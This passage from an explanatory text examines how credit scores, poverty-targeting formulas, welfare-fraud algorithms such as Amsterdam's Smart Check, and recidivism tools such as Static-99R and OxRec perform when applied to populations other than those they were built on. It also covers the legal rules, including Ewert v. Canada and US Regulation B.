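The portfolios discussed so far differ by place or by lender. A majority and a minority in the same country may also differ, and two Federal Reserve studies tested whether a credit score built on the majority would work differently for the minority. The first was the Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), and *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) extended its test.

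Both studies used a national sample of credit records from June 2003 and December 2004, matched to Social Security data on race, age and sex. Because commercial scores are secret, the researchers built their own from a pool of 312 credit-record features. The score predicts whether a person will be at least 90 days late on a payment within 18 months. It runs from 0 to 100, and here a high score means low risk.

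The researchers tested whether any feature predicted default only by standing in for race. Such a feature would lose its value among people of a single race, so they re-estimated the weights using only non-Hispanic white borrowers and applied the result to everyone. They also tried a model that included race when estimating the weights but left it out when scoring people. In the 2010 study, Avery and colleagues also chose the features again using only non-Hispanic white borrowers, so the last column below shows what happens when a lender takes both its feature list and its weights from the majority.

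| Group | Mean score, original model | Change with weights from white borrowers | Change with features and weights from white borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.2 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Black | 25.7 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Hispanic | 37.9 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Asian | 54.5 | +0.12 | −0.15 |

In the 2007 report, replacing the original weights with race-neutral ones hardly changed the averages, and only about 2% of individuals had a change of five points or more. The feature lists changed somewhat, but some of the changes were swaps between near-duplicates. For example, the share of available credit in use on all accounts replaced the same measure for revolving accounts such as credit cards. Such reordering happens within one population when features overlap.

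The findings support borrowing features, but less strongly than they first appear to. White borrowers made up 63% of the sample and black borrowers 9%, so the original model already reflected mostly white borrowers, and removing the other borrowers could not have changed it much. Neither study built a model on black borrowers alone, which would have shown whether other features or weights predict better for them.

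The Federal Reserve Board attributed the result mainly to a lack of correlation between credit features and race, which is hard to reconcile with its own sample. About 63% of black borrowers and 29% of white borrowers had the serious payment problems that put a person on a separate scorecard, a correlation of about 0.24. The result more likely arose because late payments and unpaid debts predict default in much the same way for both groups.

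The test is also narrow. The 28-point difference between the average scores of white and black borrowers remained under every version of the model, but it does not count as an effect under the studies' definition, because the features behind it also predict default among white borrowers. Most of the analysis also left out the people, about 17% of the original sample, whose records were too thin for one of the commercial scores used for comparison.

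### Age and recent immigration

The same method did find a small distortion by age. When Avery and colleagues estimated the weights in age-neutral settings, the average score of people aged 62 or over rose by up to 1.5 points and that of people under 30 fell by about 0.4. They traced the change to one feature, the average age of a person's accounts. This feature predicts default better among people of the same age than between people of different ages, so a model that ignores age gives it too little weight. The difference in points between the most typical account age of the over-62s and that of the under-30s grew from 0.72 in the original model to about 0.97 in the age-neutral ones. Pooling two regions without an indicator for region can distort a weight in the same way.

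In the 2010 study, recent immigrants' scores were lower than their repayment warranted. The study defines recent immigrants as people of at least 30 who had applied for a Social Security card in the previous ten years. Their American credit histories were short, like those of people in their early twenties, but they repaid like others of their own age. This is a relationship shift in a single feature, the length of credit history. A short history usually indicates youth among people born in the United States, but among immigrants it may only indicate when they arrived.

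Correcting the distortion by age lowered immigrants' average score by about 0.7 points, because the age-neutral weights put more emphasis on account age. Dropping account age instead raised their average by 6.7 points on the scorecard for people with clean records and roughly halved their gap with people who were not foreign-born. But it made the score less accurate overall. On that scorecard, 46% of people's scores moved at least a point in the wrong direction, while 30% moved at least a point in the right direction.

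The Board preferred to add information, such as credit records from the immigrant's home country, rent and utility bills. This would let a lender distinguish an experienced borrower who is new to the country from someone who is new to credit, which changing the weight on account age cannot do.

### Noisier scores for minority borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, built separate models for minority borrowers. They merged the credit records of 50 million Americans with property and marketing data and studied mortgage applicants. They started with VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score. Its ranking accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

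Blattner and Nelson could observe mortgage repayment only for applicants who got a mortgage, a problem known as selective labels. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card, so they checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on any of those in the following two years. This measure was correlated with mortgage default among people who got a mortgage, but it is still a proxy. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer minority status from names and addresses. When they used borrowers' self-reported race, which was available only for approved mortgages, the difference for minorities was slightly smaller.

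The Federal Reserve Board had found only small differences in accuracy between groups, but it reweighted each group to have the same spread of scores. That removes some of the differences in credit records that Blattner and Nelson set out to measure. The Board also studied everyone with a score, whereas Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants.

A score can be wrong for a group in two ways. Bias makes it too high or too low for the whole group, while noise makes it wrong by different amounts for different people. Ranking accuracy within a group helps to separate the two, because only noise lowers it. Blattner and Nelson show by simulation that noise alone can make people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group, a pattern that earlier studies had found and readers often took as evidence of bias. When scores are noisy, a very good score is partly luck,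 and the person's real risk is likely to be closer to the group's average. Default rates then change less from one score to the next, as they did for the minority and low-income applicants.

Next they divided the noise into three parts. The first comes from the model, which may have the wrong weights for a group. The second comes from the data, which may contain little information about some people. The third would remain even with the best possible data, because some people's circumstances are harder to predict.

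To measure how much of the accuracy gap was due to the model, the researchers built their own models on 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model. The tree-based models had 219 features. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in a joint model noticeably changed the gap. The separate models relied on similar features, with similar effects, so the feature ranking from one group was a good guide to the other's.

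The data explained much more. Ranking accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for those with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default.

Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of credit file and calculated how much of the gap came from the mix of types. The mix accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap for minorities, or 46%, and for 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. They describe this as a rough estimate.

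The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean records. Adding data on payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often miss, did not reduce it. More volatile incomes may explain part of it, since minority and low-income applicants with clean records were more likely to slip into default. Other data missing from the study might still reduce the gap.

### Why new weights cannot repair an empty file

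A small example shows why refitting fails here. Among people with a credit file, suppose 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have a late payment on record, which gives a ranking accuracy of 0.70. People without a file default at the same overall rate, and the lender can only assume that each has average risk. If 20% of the majority and 60% of the minority have no file, the ranking accuracy is 0.69 for the majority and 0.63 for the minority.

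The weight on late payments is correct for both groups. Fitting a model to the minority alone would give the same weight, and a more flexible model could do no better, because any formula gives the same score to everyone with an empty file. If the lender obtained rent records that were as informative about people with empty files as late payments are about everyone else, ranking accuracy would be 0.70 in both groups.

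A feature ranking from the north can be correct in the south and still lead to a poor model if the top features are blank for most southern applicants. The lender can check this before it has any southern outcomes by counting how often each borrowed feature has a usable value in the applications. If the top features are mostly blank, the lender needs new features more than it needs a few hundred extra loans for estimating weights.

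In *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with their machine learning model of default. The credit score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The model was more accurate than the credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which Albanesi and Vamossy attribute to its better performance with poor-quality data.

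This seems to contradict Blattner and Nelson, whose machine learning models did only about as well as the commercial score. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A better model can raise accuracy for minority borrowers without closing the gap if it also raises accuracy for other borrowers. It may also extract information from a thin file that an older score misses, but a file with one recent account doesn't contain much.

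### What equal precision would change

To estimate what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender's decisions. The lender combines an applicant's score with the average of the applicant's group, and relies more on the average when the score is noisy:

estimated risk = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

In the simplest case, with no other information, w is the variance of real risk in the group divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Both variances are measured on the log-odds scale, as in logistic regression.

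They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose that real risk varies equally in both groups and that, for the majority, the noise has half the variance of real risk. Then w, the weight on an applicant's own score, is 0.67 for the majority and 0.29 for the minority. If an applicant's score is two units safer than the group's average, the lender treats a majority applicant as 1.3 units safer than average and a minority applicant as only 0.6 units safer. Good borrowers in a group with high average risk lose the most, because they have the most to gain from being distinguished from the rest of their group.

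The estimate of the noise depends on how much lenders learn from their screening, which Blattner and Nelson infer from borrowers who only just qualified. American regulators periodically examine how well banks serve their local communities, and shortly before an examination banks lend to people they would narrowly have refused at another time. If these extra borrowers default much more often than the bank's other borrowers, the bank learns a lot about risk from its screening, and if they default no more often, it learns nothing.

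If scores were equally precise for minority and other applicants, the difference in their approval rates would shrink by up to about half. Nearly half of the additional minority approvals would go to people the lender had refused by mistake, since lending to them was already worthwhile. The remaining difference would come from other causes, including differences in real risk, which the calculation holds fixed.

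These figures depend on three assumptions: real risk and noise both follow normal distributions, the lender knows how noisy each applicant's score is, and the lender either approves or refuses without changing the interest rate. The calculation gives the benefit of equal precision but doesn't show how to reach it. Longer or fuller credit files could remove the noise that comes from data, but changing the scoring system would not make an unstable income predictable.

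Refusing people because they have thin credit files can also keep those files thin. The applicants get no chance to build a record, so they look just as uncertain the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". The southern lender would create the same problem if it used a northern model to refuse everyone with a short file. If it made a few trial loans to such people, those who repaid would also have a record to show other lenders.

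## Deployed systems for benefits, fraud checks and sentencing

Governments that give cash to poor households often have even less data on applicants than lenders do. In many countries, most poor people have no payslip, tax return or bank record, so an agency can't look up who qualifies. Many agencies therefore use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's living standard from facts an interviewer can observe or easily ask about. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) list the size of the household and the sex of its head among the usual predictors. Statisticians fit the formula to a survey of what a sample of households consume, and the agency applies it to everyone else.

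Here, the outcome coded 1 is poverty, and a flagged household receives a benefit instead of a refusal. Exclusion error is the share of poor households that the formula misses. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who aren't poor.

### One poverty formula for a whole country

The Poverty Probability Index is a widely used test of this kind. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) explains that its ten questions differ between countries but are the same in every region of a country. Interviewers must work out the score in the field without multiplying weights, so the designers ruled out interactions, which would let the answer to one question change the weight of another. A tin roof therefore counts for the same points in the capital as in a fishing village. The designers knew this was a risk and tested the index by region as well as nationally.

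Even within one country, such formulas explain half or less of the differences between households. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that, across nine African countries, ordinary regression explained from 12% of the variation in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso, with a median of 41%. Boosted trees explained slightly more in four countries and slightly less in five, and ranked households a little worse in all nine.

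If 40% of households are poor and the agency pays the 40% with the lowest scores, a formula as good as Burkina Faso's would miss 30% of the poor and one as weak as Ethiopia's would miss 47%, compared with 60% for a lottery. The figures for the two formulas assume that living standards and scores are normally distributed.

In *A poor means test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle used data from nine African countries and found that standard tests help keep out the non-poor but exclude many poor people. One reason is that regression predictions bunch around the average, so too few households appear to be very poor.

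The next table shows the effect of this in an invented country where 20% of coastal households and 60% of inland households are poor. The formula explains 40% of the variation within each region.

| Policy | Coast: households paid | Coast: exclusion error | Coast: inclusion error | Inland: households paid | Inland: exclusion error | Inland: inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if predicted poor, formula right on average in each region | 9% | 71% | 36% | 66% | 18% | 25% |
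| Pay if predicted poor, formula sees half the gap between regions | 18% | 51% | 47% | 49% | 34% | 19% |
| Pay the lowest-scoring 20% on the coast and 60% inland | 20% | 48% | 48% | 60% | 23% | 23% |

In the first row, the formula correctly predicts each region's average but still misses 71% of poor households on the coast. The poverty line there is far below the average, and the predictions are bunched so closely around the average that few fall below the line. Everybody inland is poorer, so the inland poor tend to be further below the line and are easier to identify. Under a pure base-rate shift, the exclusion error would have been the same in both regions.

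The second row is probably closer to what a national formula does. Regions also differ in wages, prices and distance from markets, and questions about roofs and family size may capture only part of those differences. In that case, the formula overestimates how well off households are inland and underestimates it on the coast. Inland exclusion error nearly doubles, although the formula ranks households within each region as well as before.

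Regional quotas, in the third row, remove this problem because they use only the ranking within each region. The remaining errors come from weak features, and no cut-off can remove them. Brown and colleagues found that methods focused on the poor generally did better than the standard test. One such method, quantile regression, fits a chosen point in the distribution, such as the poorest fifth, instead of the average.

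Setting quotas requires an estimate of each region's poverty rate, and counting the households predicted to be poor would give 9% on the coast instead of 20%. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) advises against using simple regression for this purpose and recommends an error adjustment. The usual version adds a random error to each prediction so that predictions vary as much as real living standards. This can give the right poverty rate for a population, but the random errors don't help identify which households are poor. The agency should use the adjusted predictions to set the quota and the original ones to select households.

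### How soon a poverty formula goes out of date

A formula can also fail without being moved to a new region if the population changes. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso by Hillebrecht and colleagues, who compared a formula, the proxy means test, with community targeting, in which villagers decide which of their neighbours are poorest. The formula was more accurate at first. Both methods became less accurate over time, but the formula declined faster, and after a year the villagers' original choices were more accurate, partly because they had implicitly given more weight to characteristics that predict future poverty.

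Both the facts about a household and the weights in the formula can become outdated. If a household has lost its cattle since the interview, the formula is using old facts, and the agency needs to visit again. If owning a phone no longer indicates wealth because everyone has one, the weight on phone ownership is wrong even if the facts are current. The agency then needs a new consumption survey, because new interviews alone wouldn't correct the weight.

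Agencies that re-estimate the weights usually discard the old estimates and start over. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* argues that this wastes the earlier surveys and proposes a Bayesian update, which starts from the old estimate and revises it according to the strength of the new evidence. Suppose the old survey gave a weight of −0.40 with a standard error of 0.05, and a smaller new survey gives −0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. The old estimate has half the standard error, so it counts four times as much, and the combined weight is −0.36.

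The update is sensible if the two surveys differ by chance. If the real weight has moved to −0.20, the update leaves most of the error in place because the old survey outweighs the new one, just as a lender's large northern sample would outweigh its southern one. An agency that expects change should count the old survey for less than its sample size suggests.

### Phone records in Togo and maps from satellites

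During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government needed to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of who they were. Its programme, Novissi, chose some recipients from mobile-phone records. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living standards, trained a model to predict those from patterns of phone use, and scored the other subscribers. They found that this missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by where they lived, as the government was considering, but more than a full household register would have. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction in four countries.

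The phone model had to generalize from the survey sample to all subscribers, a much smaller shift than moving from one country to another. Its most obvious gap is people without a phone. Like applicants with an empty credit file, they have no record to score, and they are likely to be poorer than average. Shared phones cause a related problem because one record describes several people.

Makers of satellite-based poverty maps train a model on places where a survey has measured poverty, then use it to predict poverty where they have images but no survey. Using data from ten countries, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found systematic differences in prediction errors between urban and rural areas, and showed that these differences affect policies based on the maps.

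Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Suppose half of a country's districts are urban and half are rural, wealth has the same standard deviation within each group, and urban districts are on average two of those standard deviations richer. A map that only distinguished urban from rural districts would explain 50% of the variation in wealth, more than regression did in any of the nine African countries, but it would be useless for deciding which villages to help. The comparison isn't quite fair, since districts are easier to predict than households, but it shows why a map's users need separate figures for urban and rural areas.

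### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Being flagged was a burden for applicants, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon them and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. The city disclosed several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential records.

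The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, sex, age and postcode. It flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

That cut-off was almost certain to be wrong. Caseworkers had chosen which cases to investigate, so more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the real rates were 50% and 7%, and nothing else differed, k would be 0.075 and a score of 0.56 would mean a risk of about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of 0.94. The 7% is only a rough guide, since it leaves out cases that caseworkers missed. Lighthouse Reports likewise concluded from the pilot's results that the cut-off was too low and that the city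 could easily have raised it.

The city paid much more attention to bias. It ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model by citizenship.

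| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second measure, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

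To do this, the city reweighted the training data. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if not. It weighted the other cases the opposite way. In effect, this raised the base rate for Western applicants in the training data and lowered it for non-Western applicants. On the city's test data, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between parents and people without children.

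### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city stopped the pilot that November.

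A change in the base rate could have upset the correction, because

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The original figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch cases in Lighthouse's table merited investigation. If the city equalised the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not merit investigation, must still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people. Few ordinary applicants in either group merit investigation, so the share wrongly flagged is close to the false positive rate, and non-Dutch applicants should have been about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, so a change in base rates can't be the whole explanation, and the error rates must also have changed.

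One possible cause is that the correction had to rely on features correlated with nationality, such as a person's address or benefits history, because the model had no data on nationality itself. If those correlations were different among the new applicants, the correction would have been too strong, too weak or aimed at the wrong people.

The city had not tried to correct for sex, so overcorrection doesn't easily explain the reversal between men and women. The reweighting may have had side effects, as it did for parents. The investigators' verdicts, which determined which flags counted as wrong, may also have changed. Lighthouse notes that these labels were open to interpretation. The caseworkers' own process had been more likely to wrongly burden women and Dutch people, the same groups as in the pilot.

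Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten. A 22% difference between the sexes would then be 1.4 standard errors. If the model wrongly flagged one man in five, the difference would be 2.1 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance. Lighthouse considers it difficult to attribute the worse performance to any one cause.

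Officials who had worked on the model wanted another year to test it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought that no adjustment would have been enough, because equal treatment by nationality doesn't guarantee equal treatment of groups such as migrant women. Before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, had objected that the whole system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city has gone back to using caseworkers, and both objections apply to them as well. The model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better detection among its advantages.

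Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) covers a decade of risk profiling by governments in nine countries, including Australia, Denmark, France and Colombia. It describes the profiling as a cover for discrimination and inequality.

### One Static-99R score, several reoffending rates

Courts and prisons have moved risk scores between populations for longer than welfare offices have. Static-99R, a risk tool for men convicted of sexual offences, was developed in North America and is used in many countries. It assigns points for a short list of facts, such as age and past convictions, and a table converts the total into a reoffending rate.

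Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in the meta-analysis *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment*, combined earlier samples to check the reoffending rates given for each score. Researchers had often tested whether men with high scores reoffend more than men with low ones, but rarely whether the stated rates were right. They found that men with the same score reoffended at different rates in different samples, a variation Helmus and Thornton later called "particularly striking".

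Their explanation is that men with the same score can differ in psychological risk factors that the tool doesn't record. Men in a treatment unit for those whom officials already consider dangerous may have many such factors at every score, while men in an ordinary prison have fewer. The confidence intervals printed beside the rates don't account for this, because they measure only sampling error within the original data.

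Lee and Hanson (2021), whose study appears in Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*, updated the rates with 12 samples of 7,224 men in all. These were relatively random samples from whole correctional systems, which avoids mixing ordinary prisoners with men selected for high risk. For each sample they fitted

log odds of reoffending = B₀ + B₁ × (score − 2)

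so that B₀ describes men with the middle score of 2 and B₁ shows how much each extra point adds. They expected B₀ to vary between samples and B₁ to stay about the same, and combined the estimates of each. If they were right, the tool needs only a new intercept in each population.

A model's intercept can affect whether a person is detained. Suppose that 5% of men with a score of 2 reoffend in one prison system and 10% in another, and that each further point multiplies the odds by 1.4 in both. A man with a score of 6 then has a risk of 17% in the first system and 30% in the second. By 2015, 20 US states could detain some sex offenders after their sentences ended, and most of their laws imply some absolute level of risk. If a court put that level at 25%, the man's risk would be below it in the first system and above it in the second.

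### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man convicted of murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service had used to assess him, including Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R. As Law Times reports, he argued that their makers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people and that no research had confirmed that they were valid for Indigenous people.

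The service had known of the problem for years. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, it admitted there were concerns when it responded to Ewert's complaint, and promised to seek an outside opinion but never did. It closed the complaint in 2005 and said it would review its tools. In 2007 two courts relied on that promised review when they dismissed his case. At a later hearing it emerged that the service had never completed the research.

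In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges found that the Correctional Service of Canada had failed in its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that their risk assessment tools work for Indigenous prisoners. The service had to review the tools or stop using them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018).

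The court didn't decide that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, and the case can't show what kind of error they made, if any. At least two kinds are possible. Indigenous men might reoffend at a different rate from other men at every score, in which case a new intercept would be enough. Or a feature might have a different meaning for them. If police arrest Indigenous men more readily for the same behaviour, a long record reflects how closely the police watched a man more than how he behaved, and the weight on past convictions would be too high.

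The second error is harder to detect because reoffending data usually record new arrests or convictions. If closer policing raises both the score and the recorded outcome, the tool can look accurate for Indigenous men while overstating how often they commit offences. A validation study that follows released prisoners through police records would not reveal the error. This limits the evidence any study could have given the court, but it does not justify going without one.

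### A swapped formula in the Netherlands

Validating a risk model in the right population doesn't help if the agency then installs the wrong formula. When Dutch probation services advise prosecutors and courts, they use OxRec, an Oxford University tool that predicts reoffending within two years from 13 characteristics. Researchers had validated OxRec on Dutch data, but the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the software had been making wrong predictions since 2018.

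OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for people who aren't in prison, and the programmers had swapped them. The swap understated the risk for prisoners and overstated it for everyone else. The programmers had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectorate ran the tool with and without the errors on every possible combination of inputs. It estimated that about 21% of cases would have been placed in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. For violent reoffending the figure was 6%, according to answers to parliament from the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026).

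OxRec's underestimates of the risk of general reoffending were off by about five percentage points on average, and its overestimates by six. Nobody has established how many sentences or releases these errors affected, because probation officers can depart from the score and judges make the decision. But some officers had little encouragement to depart from it, having been told in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

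The inspectorate found no programming errors in Static-99R, but the tool's only validation on Dutch sex offenders used data from 1995 to 2002. Two companion tools, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, had no Dutch validation. The Netherlands had thus used these tools for its own prisoners with little more local evidence than Canada had for Indigenous prisoners. In February 2026 the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen announced a pause in the use of OxRec until the probation services had repaired it. Officers continue to assess reoffending risk themselves, and a colleague checks their work.

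### Which failures a test could have caught

| System | Main source of error | What could have revealed it before use |
|---|---|---|
| National poverty formula | Regional averages and weak features | Testing it on surveyed households in each region |
| Smart Check's cut-off | Base rate | Comparing the training cases with ordinary applications |
| Smart Check's bias correction | Unclear, but more than the base rate | A second trial without consequences, on new applications |
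| Static-99R | Reoffending rate at each score | Following up men released locally |
| Tools in *Ewert* | Unknown, because nobody had checked | Following up released Indigenous prisoners |
| OxRec | Programming | Working out a few cases by hand |

The OxRec and cut-off errors would have taken almost no work to find. A programmer with the published OxRec formula could have calculated the risk for one prisoner and one non-prisoner and seen that the results didn't match the software's. Amsterdam already had both percentages it needed to find the cut-off error.

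Poverty formulas are the next easiest to test, because a consumption survey measures the outcome for everyone in the sample, whether or not they later receive money. The agency has to leave enough households from each region out of the model-building to test the formula on them. With 100 poor households from a region, the estimated exclusion error is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rate of 71% but not to compare two similar formulas.

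Smart Check's bias correction needed a test on new applications. The city seems to have tested it on the same applications that had revealed the bias, and a correction can fit the peculiarities of one set of people. Investigators would also have had to check a random sample of the applications the model didn't flag, or the city couldn't have known how many the model missed. Ideally, they wouldn't have seen the model's scores.

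Time is the obstacle to testing the prison tools. Under the rule of thumb of 100 people with the outcome, a study needs about 1,000 released men and five years of records if 10% reoffend in that time. A small country may not release that many men from a minority in a decade, but it could use old files to score men who left prison years ago and then look up what happened to them. Canada's prison service had 13 years between closing Ewert's complaint in 2005 and losing in court in 2018, which was enough time even to follow newly released men for five years.

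## What the law asks of a borrowed model

In *Ewert v. Canada*, the duty to test a tool on the people it was used on came from a statute about accurate prison records. Lenders in the United States and the European Union are subject to rules written for models, though few of these rules directly address moving a model between regions. To see what these rules require, suppose the southern lender keeps its national list of features and refits the weights on its 600 southern loans after all have ended, 150 of them in default.

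### Regulation B and scoring systems from elsewhere

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bars American lenders from discriminating on grounds that now include race, sex and age. Congress made an exception for age, which lenders may score under certain conditions. Section 1002.2(p) of Regulation B, the regulation that implements the Act, sets them out. A system that scores age must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which means that:

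1. its data compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period
2. its purpose is to evaluate applicants in the legitimate business interests of the lender using it
3. its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods
4. the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

A lender may obtain such a system from someone else, or build one from other lenders' records, but the four conditions still apply. If it can't validate the system on its own borrowers during development, it must do so once it has enough experience. A system that fails this validation is no longer sound "for that creditor", so a scorecard can be sound for the lender that built it but not for one that bought it. In its latest official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, repeats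 that a lender using pooled data must validate the system on its own data when they become available (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

The penalty for failing the test is mild. The system becomes "judgmental", and the lender may then consider age only to judge a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid. The lender can keep using the rest of the system. BankersOnline, a compliance website, points out that the definition doesn't matter if the system leaves out age. So the southern lender could avoid the test by dropping age from its list of features.

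A lender that keeps age in the model can't accept whatever weight the refit produces. A scoring system may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over, and with only 150 defaults the refit could easily do so by chance. The lender can't use other protected characteristics at all. The Federal Reserve (2010) lists race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, and Regulation B also protects marital status. Marital status ranked fourth in the Dutch model for the European retail card, so an American lender that borrowed that list would have to remove it.

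A larger gap is that the creditor must validate the model on its own data, but that data needn't come from the region. Suppose the lender used one model in both regions, with a ranking accuracy of 0.75 in the north and southern scores no better than random numbers from the same range. Adding the 600 southern loans to the 100,000 northern ones would lower the overall ranking accuracy by less than 0.005 and raise the overall default rate only from 10% to 10.1%, so the model would pass easily. A refitted southern model looks more like a separate system, which the lender would have to validate on southern borrowers, but the regulation doesn't define where one system ends and another begins.

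The commentary suggests monitoring a system by comparing recent applications with those used for validation, or by calculating the delinquency rate in each band of scores. The first method can't detect a relationship shift because it doesn't use outcomes. With the second, an upward base-rate shift would show up as more defaults in every band, but the bands would stay in the right order. The lender must adjust a system that "no longer predicts risk with statistical soundness", and it isn't clear whether that description covers a model that ranks applicants correctly but gives the wrong probabilities.

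### Disparate impact since July 2026

A lender that drops age still faces the question of whether it can break the Act without meaning to. Under the theory of disparate impact, which Regulation B calls the "effects test", a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A borrowed feature list can cause this kind of harm unintentionally, as when weak features led the lender to refuse more of the target region's applicants who would have repaid.

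*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a claim worked. The person suing had to identify a policy that caused a significant disparity. The lender then had to show that the policy served a legitimate purpose, which in practice meant assessing creditworthiness. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, the policy could still be unlawful if a less harmful one would have served the lender about as well. Suppose the national list left out seed debt, and the lender therefore refused many farmers from an ethnic minority who would have repaid. If the lender had used a list that included seed debt, its assessments would have been more accurate and it might have refused fewer of these farmers, so it would have had trouble defending the national list.

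In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to end effects-test claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now violates Regulation B only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it to help or harm people on that basis. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls this a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement.

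The CFPB bases its case on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The earlier regulation had relied on committee reports instead of the text. The CFPB also worries that lenders afraid of being sued will take protected characteristics into account, or avoid new policies that would widen access to credit. America's Credit Unions welcomes the change for similar reasons in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*.

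Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Their best legal argument is probably a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, one that covers home loans and is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB replies that this section also contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. The distinction is reasonable, but the court explained this part of its ruling so briefly, as the CFPB notes, that it's hard to predict what it would decide about ECOA.

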